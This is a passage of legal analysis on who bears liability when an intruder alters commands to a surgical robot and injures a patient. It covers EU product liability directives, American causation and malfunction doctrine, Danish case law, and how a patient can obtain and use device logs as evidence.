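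A hospital's failure to protect its network counts as an "omission". In the example case, even if a judge found the intruder 80 per cent to blame and the hospital 10 per cent, the patient could still collect the whole €200,000 from the manufacturer.

Article 13 applies only after the patient has proved that the robot was defective and that the defect helped to cause the injury. It does not help the patient if an intruder walks into the operating theatre and bends a sound robot's arm, because the robot had no defect. It also does not help if the robot has an open command channel but the intruder injures the patient by falsifying the blood type in the hospital's records, because the open channel did not contribute to the injury.

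The manufacturer can still cite the attacker's skill to argue that the robot was not defective. If the attack was so advanced that the public was not entitled to expect a robot to withstand it, the claim fails before Article 13 becomes relevant. The attacker's malice does not help this argument, because a command channel that accepts altered messages is equally unsafe whether the intruder wants to kill somebody or is only experimenting.

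A separate exemption protects a manufacturer that did not place the product on the market, for example because a thief took an unfinished robot from the factory. The exemption would not cover a robot in which an intruder had hidden malicious software before the sale, because the manufacturer chose to sell that robot, even though it did not know about the tampering.

Only the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom that person is responsible, can reduce the compensation. A patient under anaesthetic has done nothing wrong and is not responsible for the hospital. But someone who uses an insulin pump at home could receive less or nothing if they ignored repeated warnings to install an update, since Recital 55 gives the example of an injured person who negligently fails to install one. A user who waited a day because the pump would have to stop during the update was probably not negligent.

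### Variant B: the update the hospital did not install

In variant B, the hospital did not install the manufacturer's May update. Recital 51 of the 2024 Directive makes an exception for updates the owner does not install, because the manufacturer cannot control whether they are installed.

The manufacturer would see this as a complete defence. It found the weakness, wrote a correction and delivered it. The hospital owns the robot, so the manufacturer could hardly send staff to install the update without permission. If it still had to pay, it would gain little legal benefit from acting responsibly. It could add that a court assessing a defect must consider safety measures a company takes after sale, such as this update.

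The patient would read the recital more narrowly, as limiting liability only for missing updates. The channel was already open when the manufacturer sold the robot in January, so the patient can base the claim on that original defect without alleging that any update was missing. The hospital's failure is then a third party's omission, which does not reduce the manufacturer's liability under Article 13. Recital 55 supports this reading because it counts a failure to install updates against the injured person, and the patient neither owns nor maintains the robot.

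The patient's reading fits the text better. The manufacturer's reading would let a company sell an insecure robot, issue a correction months later and leave the risk with patients whose hospitals were slow to respond. The result is uncertain, however, because the manufacturer still controls the software, and a court may therefore judge the robot by the expectations of June rather than January. The manufacturer would then argue that the robot it was supplying by June included the correction.

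The answer would probably change if the robot had been secure in January and its encryption had become unsafe only in March. The patient would then have to argue that the missing protection was a defect that arose after the sale, and recital 51 would apply directly. If the manufacturer had promptly delivered a working update, the patient would probably lose the case against the manufacturer and have to claim against the hospital instead.

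Even then, the manufacturer would have to show that installation was outside its control. It would struggle to do so if only its own engineers could install the update, or if its notice had described an urgent correction as a routine improvement. A hospital may also need time to test an update before using the robot on patients, so a delay of a few weeks does not necessarily mean the hospital refused it.

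Recital 51 does not apply to a robot sold in 2024. The 1985 Directive has no similar provision, so a patient who proved that the channel was defective at the time of sale could rely on Article 8 despite the hospital's delay.

### Foreseeable crimes in American law

An American claimant must show that the defect was a proximate cause of the injury, meaning one connected closely enough to it for the law to impose liability. Section 448 of the Second Restatement treats a third person's crime as a superseding cause even if the defendant's negligence created the opportunity for it. The rule does not apply if the defendant realised, or should have realised, that it might create such an opportunity and that somebody might take it. The Michigan decision *Johnston v. Harris* quotes both the rule and the exception.

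Section 449 is more helpful to the patient. If the likelihood of a third person's act is one of the hazards that make the defendant negligent, that act does not excuse the defendant, even if it is a crime. *Wallace v. Der-Ohanian*, a case about the duty of people who look after children, quotes an earlier version of this rule. The rule fits the open command channel well, because the main reason to authenticate commands is that somebody might alter them. It would make little sense to blame a manufacturer for leaving out that protection and then excuse it because somebody altered a command.

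Butler (2017), in *Products Liability and the Internet of (Insecure) Things*, similarly argues that manufacturers of connected devices have ample notice of attacks and can therefore foresee them. The article mainly concerns cameras and video recorders that attackers used to overload websites, where the victim may have no connection to the hacked device. A surgical patient has a stronger claim because the injury is physical and the robot is operating on that patient.

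### Cockpit doors and fertiliser bombs

The most useful American product case is *In Re September 11 Litigation* (2003), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. People injured at the Pentagon and relatives of passengers sued Boeing, alleging that weak cockpit doors had let the hijackers take over its aircraft. Boeing asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that the terrorists' crimes had broken the chain of causation.

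Judge Alvin Hellerstein allowed the main claims to continue. He wrote that an intruder taking over the cockpit was "the very risk that Boeing should reasonably have foreseen". Before 2001, terrorists had hijacked aircraft and carried out suicide bombings, but had not combined the two. That did not defeat the claims, because the applicable state law required only that some injury was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened.

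This reasoning would help a patient answer the manufacturer's best point, that nobody has proved an attacker ever injured a patient through a surgical robot. By 2027, the manufacturer would know that intruders regularly entered hospital networks and that researchers had taken control of the RAVEN II in 2015. Those facts make it foreseeable that an intruder could take control of a surgical robot through a hospital network, even if that had not yet happened in an operating theatre.

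Boeing also argued that its doors did not have to be safe for hijackers, who were not their intended users. Judge Hellerstein answered that the intended user of a door is the person who wants it to stay closed. The same reasoning would apply to a robot's data link, since a check on commands is meant to protect the surgeon and patient from anyone else who tries to use the link.

A manufacturer would prefer to rely on the fertiliser cases that Judge Hellerstein distinguished. In *PA of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp. et al*, the owner of the World Trade Center sued fertiliser manufacturers over the 1993 bombing, which killed six people. The appeal court rejected the claims in an opinion by Roth, as another court did after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The fertilisers were lawful and useful, and the bombers had mixed them with other ingredients to make explosives. An attack on a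 surgical robot is closer to the hijackings, because the intruder uses the robot's normal ability to move instruments inside a patient and does not have to turn it into something else.

An older railway case discussed in the September 11 decision is harder for the patient to overcome. A six-year-old boy moved a switch beneath a stopped train, which derailed when it started again. The Virginia Supreme Court excused the railway, partly because nobody had tampered with the switch before. A robot manufacturer could similarly argue that there had been no known incidents. But the railway would have needed employees at or near almost every switch to guard against such tampering, whereas a robot can check commands automatically.

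The Boeing ruling is a limited precedent. It came before the parties had developed the evidence, so Judge Hellerstein did not decide whether the doors were defective or had caused the deaths. He also left Boeing free to argue later that privacy was a reasonable aim for the design.

In a later ruling, he refused to hold United Airlines responsible for the collapse of another building, Tower 7. JURIST's *Federal judge grants summary judgment against 9/11 negligence claim* (2012) reports that he considered the chain of events too remote because the terrorists had passed a checkpoint in one city, flown to another and boarded a different airline's aircraft. According to Steptoe's *Judge Hellerstein rules United not liable for World Trade Center Tower 7*, he also cited the danger of "potentially limitless liability". The patient on the operating table is an obvious victim of an attack on the robot,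 but the manufacturer's liability is less clear if the intruder uses the robot to reach the hospital's medicine records and harms a patient in another ward.

In variant B, an American manufacturer could argue that the hospital's failure to update the robot was a superseding cause. Butler gives this argument some support, accepting that a user who rejects an update might break the causal chain, but suggests that the manufacturer's direct control over the device would also be relevant. The argument would be fairly weak after one month, because manufacturers know that hospitals cannot always update equipment at once. It would be much stronger if the hospital had received a clear warning but kept using the robot for a year without updating it or giving a reason. A jury would probably have to decide between these possibilities.

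### Attacks by states and terrorists

A foreign state may attack with more time, money and technical knowledge than an ordinary criminal. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja believe that such an attack could count under Danish law as force majeure, an event so exceptional that the manufacturer would probably not be liable. Their example is software like Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment. They would treat a terrorist attack similarly unless it was simple and easy to prevent.

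Their exception is more useful than their general rule. An attacker's name or nationality does not determine how hard the attack was to stop, since a state might use a simple weakness and a private criminal might invent a method that no manufacturer could have expected.

The strict liability rules also contain no separate exemption for force majeure. Neither Article 11 of the 2024 Directive nor the 1985 Directive includes one, and Article 13 of the 2024 Directive applies to third parties without excluding governments. A manufacturer facing an extraordinary attack would therefore have to argue that its robot was not defective or that the defect did not cause the injury. Force majeure might still help it in a Danish claim based on fault.

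A defence based on a state attack would also be difficult in practice, because the manufacturer would normally have to show who was responsible, and Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja limit their study to attacks whose source nobody can identify with certainty. The manufacturer would also have to admit that an attack took place, which is one of the hardest things for the patient to prove.

American courts have excused defendants after attacks by states. *In Re Korean Air Lines Disaster of September 1, 1983* (1985) arose after Soviet fighters shot down a passenger aircraft, killing all 269 people on board. Chief Judge Robinson assumed that faulty navigation equipment had sent the aircraft off course, but still ruled for Boeing and the equipment's manufacturer, Litton. He held that they had no duty to foresee a deliberate missile attack in breach of international rules, and that the attack was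 a superseding cause in any case. He compared it with the sinking of the *Lusitania* in 1915, for which an American court had blamed Germany rather than the shipping company, despite Germany's earlier warnings.

These cases are less favourable to a robot manufacturer than they seem. Robinson accepted that manufacturers must sometimes guard against crimes, and said it did not matter whether the Soviet action was criminal. His decision depended on what Boeing and Litton could foresee and control. Better navigation might have kept the aircraft out of danger, but it could not have stopped a missile. Authentication, however, can stop an altered command, whoever sends it.

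### The piracy case

The Danish case U.2011.354Ø is also about an attack that the defendant may have been unable to stop. Somali pirates captured a ship, and its crew sought compensation. According to Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja, the crew complained that the captain had not increased the watch in dangerous waters or taught them to use the alarms. The judge agreed there had been carelessness but rejected the claim because the pirates would have captured the ship anyway.

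This was a negligence case, not a strict liability case, but its reasoning is still relevant to causation under the directives. That reasoning does not give manufacturers a general defence when their customers suffer overwhelming attacks.

Whether the defect caused the injury depends on what would have happened without it. In the example case, a robot that checked its commands would have rejected the altered messages, so the manufacturer could not say that the injury would have occurred anyway. The manufacturer would have a better argument if the intruder had taken control of the surgeon's console. Even a robot that checked its commands might then have accepted the false ones as genuine. If so, the missing check would have made no difference, and the patient would need to show another defect, perhaps in the console.

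Claiming that an attack was overwhelming could be risky for a manufacturer. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja point out that the manufacturer then has to describe the attack and its robot's defences. The patient's experts could use that information to find a protection that would have worked.

### Recovering money from the hospital or a supplier

After paying the patient, the manufacturer can seek a contribution from others who share responsibility. Article 14 of the 2024 Directive gives it this right against other businesses liable under the Directive, such as the supplier of a defective component. An ordinary hospital is not liable under the Directive, so the manufacturer has to seek a contribution from it under national law or their contract.

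In Variant B, if a Danish court found the hospital 40 per cent responsible because it had ignored a clear warning, the manufacturer might recover €80,000 of the €200,000. It would bear the other €120,000, along with the risk that it could not prove the hospital's fault. In the main example, its claim would be much weaker, because it knew about the open channel for two months without telling the hospital.

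A hospital that substantially modifies the robot without the manufacturer's consent and puts it back into service can count as the manufacturer of the modified robot. It would not be liable for damage that it could show came from a part it had not changed.

Whether the manufacturer can recover from a component supplier depends largely on which of them left out the missing protection. If the manufacturer ordered command software with an authentication check and the supplier left it out, the manufacturer could seek the full €200,000. If the supplier followed a specification that did not include the check, it could defend itself by showing that the defect came from the robot's design or the manufacturer's instructions.

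Under the Directive, a manufacturer may agree by contract not to seek reimbursement from a software supplier that was a micro or small enterprise when it placed the software on the market. The patient can still sue that supplier, because the agreement binds only the two companies.

The intruder should bear most of the loss, but a right to recover from an unknown person is worthless. In Europe, the manufacturer, not the patient, bears the risk that the intruder is never identified. In some American states, each defendant pays only the percentage of fault that the jury assigns to it, so a patient could lose the intruder's share. The Third Restatement recommends instead that a defendant who failed to protect someone from a specific risk of deliberate harm must also pay the deliberate wrongdoer's share.

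### Who should bear the loss?

Butler argues that manufacturers should be liable because they can often prevent attacks at the lowest cost. Suing attackers does little to deter them, and users may not notice or understand a weakness in a device. A manufacturer can write one fix and send it to every customer. Butler would therefore impose a duty on manufacturers to supply updates for serious vulnerabilities that they know or should know about. Courts would weigh the cost of the update against the danger.

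Liability also spreads the loss. A manufacturer can buy insurance and include the cost in the robot's price, so that many buyers each pay a little instead of one injured patient paying everything. Judge Hellerstein listed this ability among the factors relevant to whether Boeing's design was unreasonably dangerous. It is a sensible reason to make the manufacturer bear the loss rather than the patient, but it is not enough on its own. If it were, a well-insured company would have to pay for every crime committed with its product.

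Opponents of liability fear it would have no clear limit. This concern is serious for the attacks Butler describes, one of which used more than a million hacked devices and could have harmed countless businesses. It is less serious for surgical robots, which usually operate on one patient at a time. In other cases, New York's highest court has drawn a workable line by allowing claims for personal injury and property damage but not for purely financial losses suffered by everyone in an affected area.

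Insurance is a harder problem, because one weakness can affect a whole fleet of robots. Suppose a manufacturer has 1,000 robots that perform 300,000 operations a year, and each injury costs €200,000. One injury a year adds about 67 cents to each operation's cost. If an attacker injures 300 patients in one day, the claims come to €60 million, or €200 for each operation that year. Insurers can predict scattered accidents fairly well, but they have little basis for estimating the chance of such an attack and may limit or refuse cover.

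After the September 11 attacks, Congress capped the defendants' liability at the limits of their insurance and created a public compensation fund. Victims who used the fund did not have to prove fault, but they could expect less than they might have won in court. The 2024 Directive allows no such cap, but the lack of a cap protects patients only while the manufacturer remains solvent. If the manufacturer becomes insolvent, member states may compensate patients through a separate scheme, but they do not have to create one.

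Liability could also make useful devices more expensive or lead manufacturers not to sell them. Butler acknowledges concerns that security rules could slow innovation. A patient who cannot have robotic surgery because the hospital could not afford the robot also suffers a loss, but cannot sue over it. However, this objection is weak where a manufacturer left out an inexpensive check on commands, because courts can already weigh a protection's cost and its effect on surgery when they decide whether a robot is defective.

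Butler's argument about cost can also apply to the hospital, which may be able to prevent an attack more cheaply than anyone else by installing a safe update once one is available. That is a good reason to let the manufacturer recover money from a careless hospital, but not to reduce the patient's compensation, because the patient could neither install the update nor know that it was missing.

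## How can a patient prove that an attack happened and caused the injury?

A patient who sues the manufacturer has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The patient does not have to identify the attacker, and sometimes does not have to prove that there was an attack. The 2024 Directive makes defect and causation easier to prove, because a court can order the manufacturer to disclose its files and can presume a defect or a causal link. American courts sometimes let a jury infer a defect from a malfunction, but a patient with only a fault code would probably lose, as Roland Mracek did after a da Vinci robot failed during his operation.

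### Malfunction, attack, defect and cause

After an injury like the one in the example case, four questions are easy to confuse: whether the robot malfunctioned, whether somebody attacked it, whether the security weakness was a defect, and whether that defect caused the injury. A robot can malfunction because of a worn cable, with no attack involved, and an intruder can copy its logs without disrupting how it works. An attacked robot can also carry out a false command perfectly, so an engineer who tests it afterwards finds nothing broken.

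The patient always has to address defect and causation, but whether they must also prove an attack depends on the alleged defect. If the patient claims that the command channel was open, they have to show that false commands came through it, because otherwise the open channel did not cause the torn artery. If they claim that the robot moved without the surgeon's command, an attack is only one possible explanation, and they may not have to prove whether an attack or a mechanical fault caused the movement. A careful lawyer would make both claims from the start.

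The patient does not need to prove who the attacker was or what that person intended. Those questions matter to the police, since a prosecutor cannot convict an unknown person, but a civil court can find that someone altered the commands without naming anyone. A police investigation can still help the patient. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja point out that claimants in Danish compensation cases can use evidence from a criminal case, which lightens their burden of proof. For example, if the police traced the false commands to a computer on the hospital network, that evidence would help the patient even if nobody learned who was using the computer.

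### The evidence after an operation

The patient was under anaesthetic and holds almost none of the evidence.

| Evidence | Who usually has it | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Console log | Hospital or manufacturer | Which commands the console sent | Does not show what reached the robot |
| Robot log | Hospital or manufacturer | Which commands arrived and how the arms moved | May not show who sent a command |
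| Network records | Hospital | Unknown machines or unusual traffic | May omit the content of messages |
| Video | Hospital | When and how the instrument moved | Does not show why it moved |
| Design and test files | Manufacturer | Missing protections and known weaknesses | Do not show that anyone used a weakness |
| Surgeon's testimony | Surgeon | Whether the movement was intended | The surgeon may also be a defendant |

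The best evidence of altered commands would be a mismatch between the console log and the robot log. If the robot received a different command from the one the console sent, neither the surgeon's hand nor the robot's motors caused the difference. A random transmission error might have, but it would rarely produce a series of valid commands for a smooth movement. If the two logs agree but the instrument moved differently, the cause is inside the robot and could be a worn part or altered motor commands like those in the RAVEN II experiments. If the logs and the movement all agree, the surgeon probably gave the command, though a falsified picture may have misled the surgeon or an intruder may have controlled the console.

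This comparison requires detailed logs and accurate clocks. At a thousand commands a second, clocks that differ by half a second put the two logs 500 commands out of step, unless each command is numbered. The robot log is much less useful alone. If the robot does not authenticate its commands, an intruder can send them, and the patient can use the log to prove that a command arrived but not whether it came from the surgeon's console.

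The fault code in the example case is even less informative. It shows that the software detected some problem, but an altered command may pass the robot's checks and produce no code. The code may have appeared because an arm reached a limit after the false movement, because someone pressed the emergency stop, or because of an unrelated fault. An expert would need the manufacturer's explanation of the code and the data from the seconds before it.

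### What medical devices record

A device is forensically ready if it preserves usable evidence before anyone knows there will be an investigation. Most research on this concerns devices other than surgical robots. Many modern heart monitors, infusion pumps and ventilators log data automatically, according to *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors* (2016), which examined one company's patient monitors. Their logs list alarms and user actions. This is enough to show that somebody silenced an alarm, but an investigator who suspects an intruder also needs to know whether the recorded user did it.

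Some attacks may leave no trace that staff would notice. *A modular risk management framework for integrating cybersecurity and patient safety* (2026) discusses a weakness that security researchers discovered in an infusion pump in 2015. An intruder on the hospital network could have used it to change the pump's dose limits, and the hospital had no system to alert clinical or technical staff to such a change.

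Records can also disappear. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* (2019) describes a hospital that suspected a doctor facing a malpractice claim of tampering with a life-critical device, and sent the device to its manufacturer. The manufacturer found that someone had wiped the evidence of patient care, but could not tell who, when or why. The article recommends tamper-evident logs, which reveal later changes, and notes that a draft of the FDA's premarket guidance called for devices to capture forensically sound evidence.

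Investigators could learn much more from a robot's internal messages than from its fault codes. *Forensic Investigation in Robots* examines recordings from the Robot Operating System, which is widely used robot software. Investigators can use these recordings to reconstruct events and diagnose failures. The files are difficult to read without specialised tools. Older versions of the system send messages as plain text. A surgical robot's manufacturer may use a different format that only its own engineers can read.

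Hospitals can keep a copy of the robot's logs on a separate system, so that evidence remains if an intruder erases the original. *Guidance on digital forensics and protective monitoring specifications*, a 2025 government document for makers of network equipment, recommends sending logs to a remote system where feasible and storing them in a format that investigators can easily analyse. Intuitive's online service already collects system logs from its robots, so a manufacturer may have a copy even if the hospital has lost its own.

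A video of the operation may not exist, even though robotic surgery depends on a camera. *Computer vision in surgery* (2022) cites a survey in which surgeons recorded fewer than 40 per cent of their cases but wanted to record up to 80 per cent. Legal worries were one of the obstacles, although in an attack case the video might be the surgeon's best defence.

Ordinary reviews of surgery often depend on brief reports and people's memories. Surgical data recorders, modelled on aircraft black boxes, can combine video and sound with the patient's vital signs and device data, according to *Enhancing Surgical Safety and Efficiency* (2025). However, *The OR black box in urology* (2026) finds that systematic monitoring during operations is still largely absent from routine practice. Another 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, warns that it may be practically impossible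 to reconstruct what caused an injury in robotic surgery without audit trails that work across systems.

The patient's lawyer should therefore ask the hospital immediately to preserve the robot's data and the network records, because a repair or software update could overwrite them. Losing evidence can defeat a claim even when the patient is not to blame, as in *Bowman v. American Medical Systems* (1998), an American case described in *A Broken Theory* (Beglinger, 2019). The patient asked the doctor to keep a failed implant for examination, but the doctor did not. The court ruled for the manufacturer, which had lost the chance to examine the implant.

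### Treacle, peat and indirect proof in Denmark

Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja distinguish two ways of linking a defect to an injury in Danish law. The link is direct if someone can see it physically or read it from log files, and indirect if the court has to infer it from the circumstances.

In U.1939.16H, a farmer's cattle died after eating black treacle, a feed supplement. A vet could not prove clinically that the treacle had poisoned them, but only the animals that had eaten the manufacturer's treacle died in the following week. The farmer also had expert evidence that the cattle had been healthy and argued that nobody had overfed or otherwise harmed them. The manufacturer denied the link but offered no other explanation. The Danish Supreme Court saw none either and decided for the farmer.

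The claimant in U.2003.1706H grew roses in peat from the defendant. Both sides agreed that the roses grew badly because they lacked oxygen. The claimant argued that only the peat could explain this, because the problem stopped after a change of peat. But an expert found the peat fit for use, and the Supreme Court rejected the claim. The improvement after the change did not prove that the original peat had caused the damage or differed from what the parties had agreed.

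The farmer had a comparison group and had dealt with the other likely causes, while the grower relied mainly on a coincidence in time, and the expert evidence favoured the defendant. A patient who could show only that the robot displayed a fault code when the artery tore would be closer to the grower's position.

Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja are more optimistic and think a patient who lacks revealing logs or design documents would probably succeed with an indirect link. They reason that the peat case concerned a product that suddenly seemed to become defective, whereas a robot with inadequate defences was meant to resist threats and normally comes with maintenance and updates. They expect the indirect link to fail if the purchase didn't include a service agreement.

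That reasoning helps to show that the robot could have been defective, but not that anyone used its weakness during the operation. Their emphasis on the service agreement is also puzzling, because such an agreement may affect what security the manufacturer had to provide but does little to show whether somebody altered a command in June.

The patient would do better to copy the farmer's method. An expert would have to address the surgeon's own movements, worn parts, poor maintenance and ordinary software faults as other possible causes. An inspection that found no fault in the motors and cables would help the patient, unlike the expert's finding in the peat case, because the patient alleges a missing check rather than a broken part. The best comparison would be with other robots. If two robots on the same hospital network moved unexpectedly that day while the same model worked normally elsewhere,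 an attack through the network would be much more likely.

The same paper also describes a use for *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". If the patient shows that no human error caused the injury, the manufacturer has to explain the failure. Blaming an ordinary safety defect would not help, because the manufacturer would be liable for that too. This puts useful pressure on the manufacturer but does not cover the possibility that the hospital damaged the robot or that an intruder defeated adequate protection.

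In a claim based on fault, a Danish court can reverse the burden of proof if the defendant holds all the evidence. The manufacturer would then have to prove that it was not careless. Courts rarely do this. They may also apply a stricter standard of care, as in U.1957.109H, where a 14-year-old girl fell from an amusement ride because the back of her seat failed. The park had to pay because the seat was too weak for its purpose and the park could not disprove this.

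### Access to the regulator's files

Article 10(14) of the MDR gives the patient another way to obtain documents. The authority that supervises medical devices can require the manufacturer to provide all the documentation needed to show that a robot complies with the regulation. If the authority has reason to believe that the robot caused damage, it must, on request, help the injured patient obtain that documentation.

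This could give the patient the manufacturer's risk analysis and security tests before a lawsuit begins. If the risk analysis omitted altered commands, an expert could use it to show that the designers had overlooked the danger. If it listed the danger and the manufacturer did nothing, the evidence would be even stronger. The documentation would not necessarily include the robot's log from the operation, and the hospital would still hold the network records.

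The right is limited by data protection rules and by the manufacturer's intellectual property, which the authority must respect unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja think that attacks on surgical robots would probably meet this public interest test, because the same weakness may endanger other patients. They add that Danish courts can hear civil cases behind closed doors, which may make the authority more willing to release sensitive documents.

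The authority may also decline to help if courts ordinarily handle the disclosure of such documents during legal proceedings. This exception could become more important now that the 2024 Directive requires every member state to provide for disclosure in court, because an authority might tell the patient to sue first. In the example case, the fault code and the surgeon's account should still be enough to request an investigation, since the authority needs only reason to believe that the robot caused the damage.

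### Disclosure under the 2024 Directive

Article 9 of the European Union's 2024 Directive requires the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has sued and presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The patient does not have to prove the attack first. They should normally be able to show plausibility with a statement from the surgeon that the instrument moved without a command, the fault code, and an expert's explanation of how an intruder could cause such a movement.

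The patient could then ask for the full log, the meaning of the code, the software version, the security tests, reports of similar incidents, and whatever the company wrote after it discovered the open channel in April. The request must be necessary and proportionate, so a demand for every document about every robot the company has sold would probably fail.

If the evidence is hard to understand, the court can order the manufacturer to present it in an accessible form, as long as the cost and effort are proportionate. The Directive's preamble also covers documents that the manufacturer has to create by compiling or classifying material it already has, so a manufacturer could have to turn raw log files into a readable timeline. It could not refuse merely because its code is a trade secret, but the court could restrict who sees the material or attends the hearing.

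This is a big change in countries where claimants have had little access to companies' files. Taylor Wessing's *product liability directive* notes that extensive disclosure is familiar in England and Ireland, but many member states have had very limited rules until now.

Article 9 covers disclosure only by the parties to the case and leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If the patient sues only the manufacturer, access to the hospital's network records therefore depends on national rules. The manufacturer can also request evidence from the patient, such as medical records that might show another cause of the bleeding. Disclosure also cannot provide data that the robot never recorded.

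### When a court presumes a defect or a cause

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the patient but lets the court presume certain facts. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption.

| What the patient establishes | What the court presumes | How the manufacturer can respond |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | Show that it complied, or prove by other means that the robot was safe |
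| The robot breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | Dispute the breach, or show that other protection made the robot safe enough |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | Defect | Show that the robot followed the surgeon's command, or that an outside cause defeated adequate protection |
| The robot was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | Show that something else caused the injury |
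| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Dispute the difficulty or the likelihood, or disprove the presumed fact |

If the manufacturer withheld the April reports after a court ordered it to produce them, the court would presume that the robot was defective, but would not automatically presume that the defect tore the artery. A manufacturer that kept no detailed log could answer that it had nothing more to disclose.

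A sparse log could instead lead to a presumption if the law required the robot to record more. The Directive's preamble gives failure to log what the law requires as an example of a breach of safety rules. But the MDR does not specify what a surgical robot must log. The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, but that duty does not yet apply to medical devices, and the example robot seems to contain no AI. So the bare fault code probably does not trigger a presumption by itself.

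**Breach of safety rules.** The patient has a better argument that the open channel breached the MDR's requirement to protect against unauthorised access. That rule is meant to keep the device working as intended, so a torn artery is the kind of harm it should prevent. An incomplete label would not have the same effect, because it is unrelated to this injury. The manufacturer could respond that the robot had another effective protection, such as a separate check that rejected dangerous movements.

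The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in foreseeable use. A surgical instrument that moves into an artery without the surgeon's command seems just as obvious a malfunction. The fault code supports this argument but does not prove it, so the patient would also need the surgeon's testimony or a video.

The manufacturer might object that an attack is not an ordinary circumstance. The patient could answer that the surgeon was using the robot in the ordinary way and that nobody in the operating theatre did anything unusual. The objection is also risky, because a manufacturer that blames an intruder to rebut the presumption would have to show that there was an attack and explain why a safe robot would have obeyed the false command. It could explain this if the intruder had defeated sound authentication, but would struggle to if the robot had no authentication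 at all.

Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Under the preamble, courts should rely mainly on similar cases to decide this. No injury through an open command channel has been proven, but the FDA reports studied by Alemzadeh and colleagues include injuries from unintended instrument operation. A patient could use them to argue that torn tissue is a typical result of an uncommanded movement. The manufacturer would reply that accidental malfunctions are not evidence of what happens when a channel lacks authentication. The patient's comparison reasonably supports an account of how the artery tore, but it does not show that the false movement came through the channel.

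Article 10(4) applies if, despite disclosure, technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link. The preamble gives innovative medical devices as an example. The patient must give reasons for the difficulty but need not prove it, and then has to show only that the defect or the link is likely.

This standard is lower than many national courts normally apply, since some require a high degree of probability, but it still requires more than a mere possibility. An open channel and a fault code show only that an attack could have happened. If the surgeon also denied giving the command, the mechanical parts passed inspection and the network records showed an unknown machine sending traffic to the robot, a court could reasonably find an attack likely. Without the network records, the patient should rely mainly on obvious malfunction.

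The manufacturer can dispute that the case is difficult to prove. If a complete log would quickly settle the matter, the patient does not need the presumption. The manufacturer can also offer a more likely explanation for the injury, supported by evidence such as a video of the surgeon moving the instrument into the artery. A vague reference to the complexity of surgery should not be enough, because that complexity is one of the reasons for the presumption.

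These rules do not help the patient in variant A, because the robot reached the market in 2024. That patient would have to rely on indirect proof, the regulator's files and whatever disclosure national law allows. An English claimant would also lack the new presumptions, but could obtain the manufacturer's documents through the established disclosure process.

### The American malfunction theory and Mracek's case

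American claimants who cannot identify a specific defect can use the malfunction theory to prove one through circumstantial evidence. According to Beglinger, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania first set out the theory in *Rogers v. Johnson & Johnson* (1989), in which plaster on a patient's leg had caused burns. The claimant has to show that the product malfunctioned and offer evidence that rules out abnormal use and other reasonable causes. In *Rogers*, evidence of medical negligence did not automatically defeat the claim, because a defective product and a careless doctor can both contribute to an injury.

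Roland Mracek chose robotic surgery for prostate cancer partly because he feared erectile dysfunction. During the operation, the da Vinci robot repeatedly displayed error messages. The surgical team restarted it and called the manufacturer's support line, but the robot stopped working. The team finished with ordinary keyhole instruments after losing nearly 45 minutes. Mracek had visible bleeding a week later and was left with daily abdominal pain and erectile dysfunction.

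Mracek sued Intuitive and lost without a jury trial. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2009), the federal trial court said that under the malfunction theory he did not need an expert to explain exactly how the robot was defective, but that he had not ruled out other reasonable causes. The court accepted Intuitive's argument that the operation involved other equipment and that any number of causes could have been responsible. It also noted that the surgeon's report did not link the robot's problems to Mracek's erectile dysfunction.

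The appeal court upheld the decision in 2010. It found that a jury could not clearly see a defect from the error messages and that Mracek had no evidence from which a jury could infer that the malfunction had caused his injuries. The second reason is persuasive because prostate surgery can cause erectile dysfunction even when all the equipment works, so Mracek needed medical evidence that the malfunction was the cause. The trial court's reasoning about other causes is less convincing because it let Intuitive rely on unspecified possibilities that a patient had little means of ruling out.

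Some other courts have been more generous to plaintiffs. In *Lindsay v. McDonnell Douglas*, a claim over a fatal aircraft crash could go to a jury even though the accident report listed three possible causes. But in *Ford v. Ridgway*, a man burned in a truck fire lost because his expert could not rule out part of the fuel system as a possible cause. Connecticut's Supreme Court takes a middle course. It considers the product's age and history, how it malfunctioned, whether similar products failed in the same way, and what else could have caused the accident.

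### Beglinger's proposal

Beglinger, then a law student, argues that patients should not have to rule out every other cause when a surgical robot fails. Under this proposal, if a robot malfunctioned without abnormal use, the court would infer a defect and presume that there was no other reasonable cause. The manufacturer could rebut this with evidence of another specific cause. In Mracek's case, Intuitive would have had to do more than point to the complexity of the operation.

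The proposal sensibly places the task on the manufacturer, which knows the robot's design and can compare its failure with others in the same model. It has a similar aim to Article 10 of the 2024 Directive but is more generous to the patient in one respect, because a patient injured by a surgical robot would not have to argue that proof is excessively difficult.

Critics fear that a broad malfunction theory would turn manufacturers into insurers and discourage new technology. Beglinger replies that surgical robot cases are rare and that federal safety rules already make manufacturers responsible for their devices. But cases may be rare partly because they are so hard to prove, and making them easier to prove could bring more of them. Beglinger also assumes that surgical robots go through the FDA's strictest approval process, which most of them have not. A better answer is that a manufacturer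 with good records could still rebut the presumption.

Beglinger acknowledges that the proposal would not necessarily have saved Mracek's claim. It would have helped Mracek prove a defect, but he would still have had to connect the defect to his injuries. Beglinger expects the manufacturer's evidence about other causes to help clarify that connection too. It might, but information about a robot's electronics is of little use in explaining why a patient has erectile dysfunction.

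### The fault code in an American court

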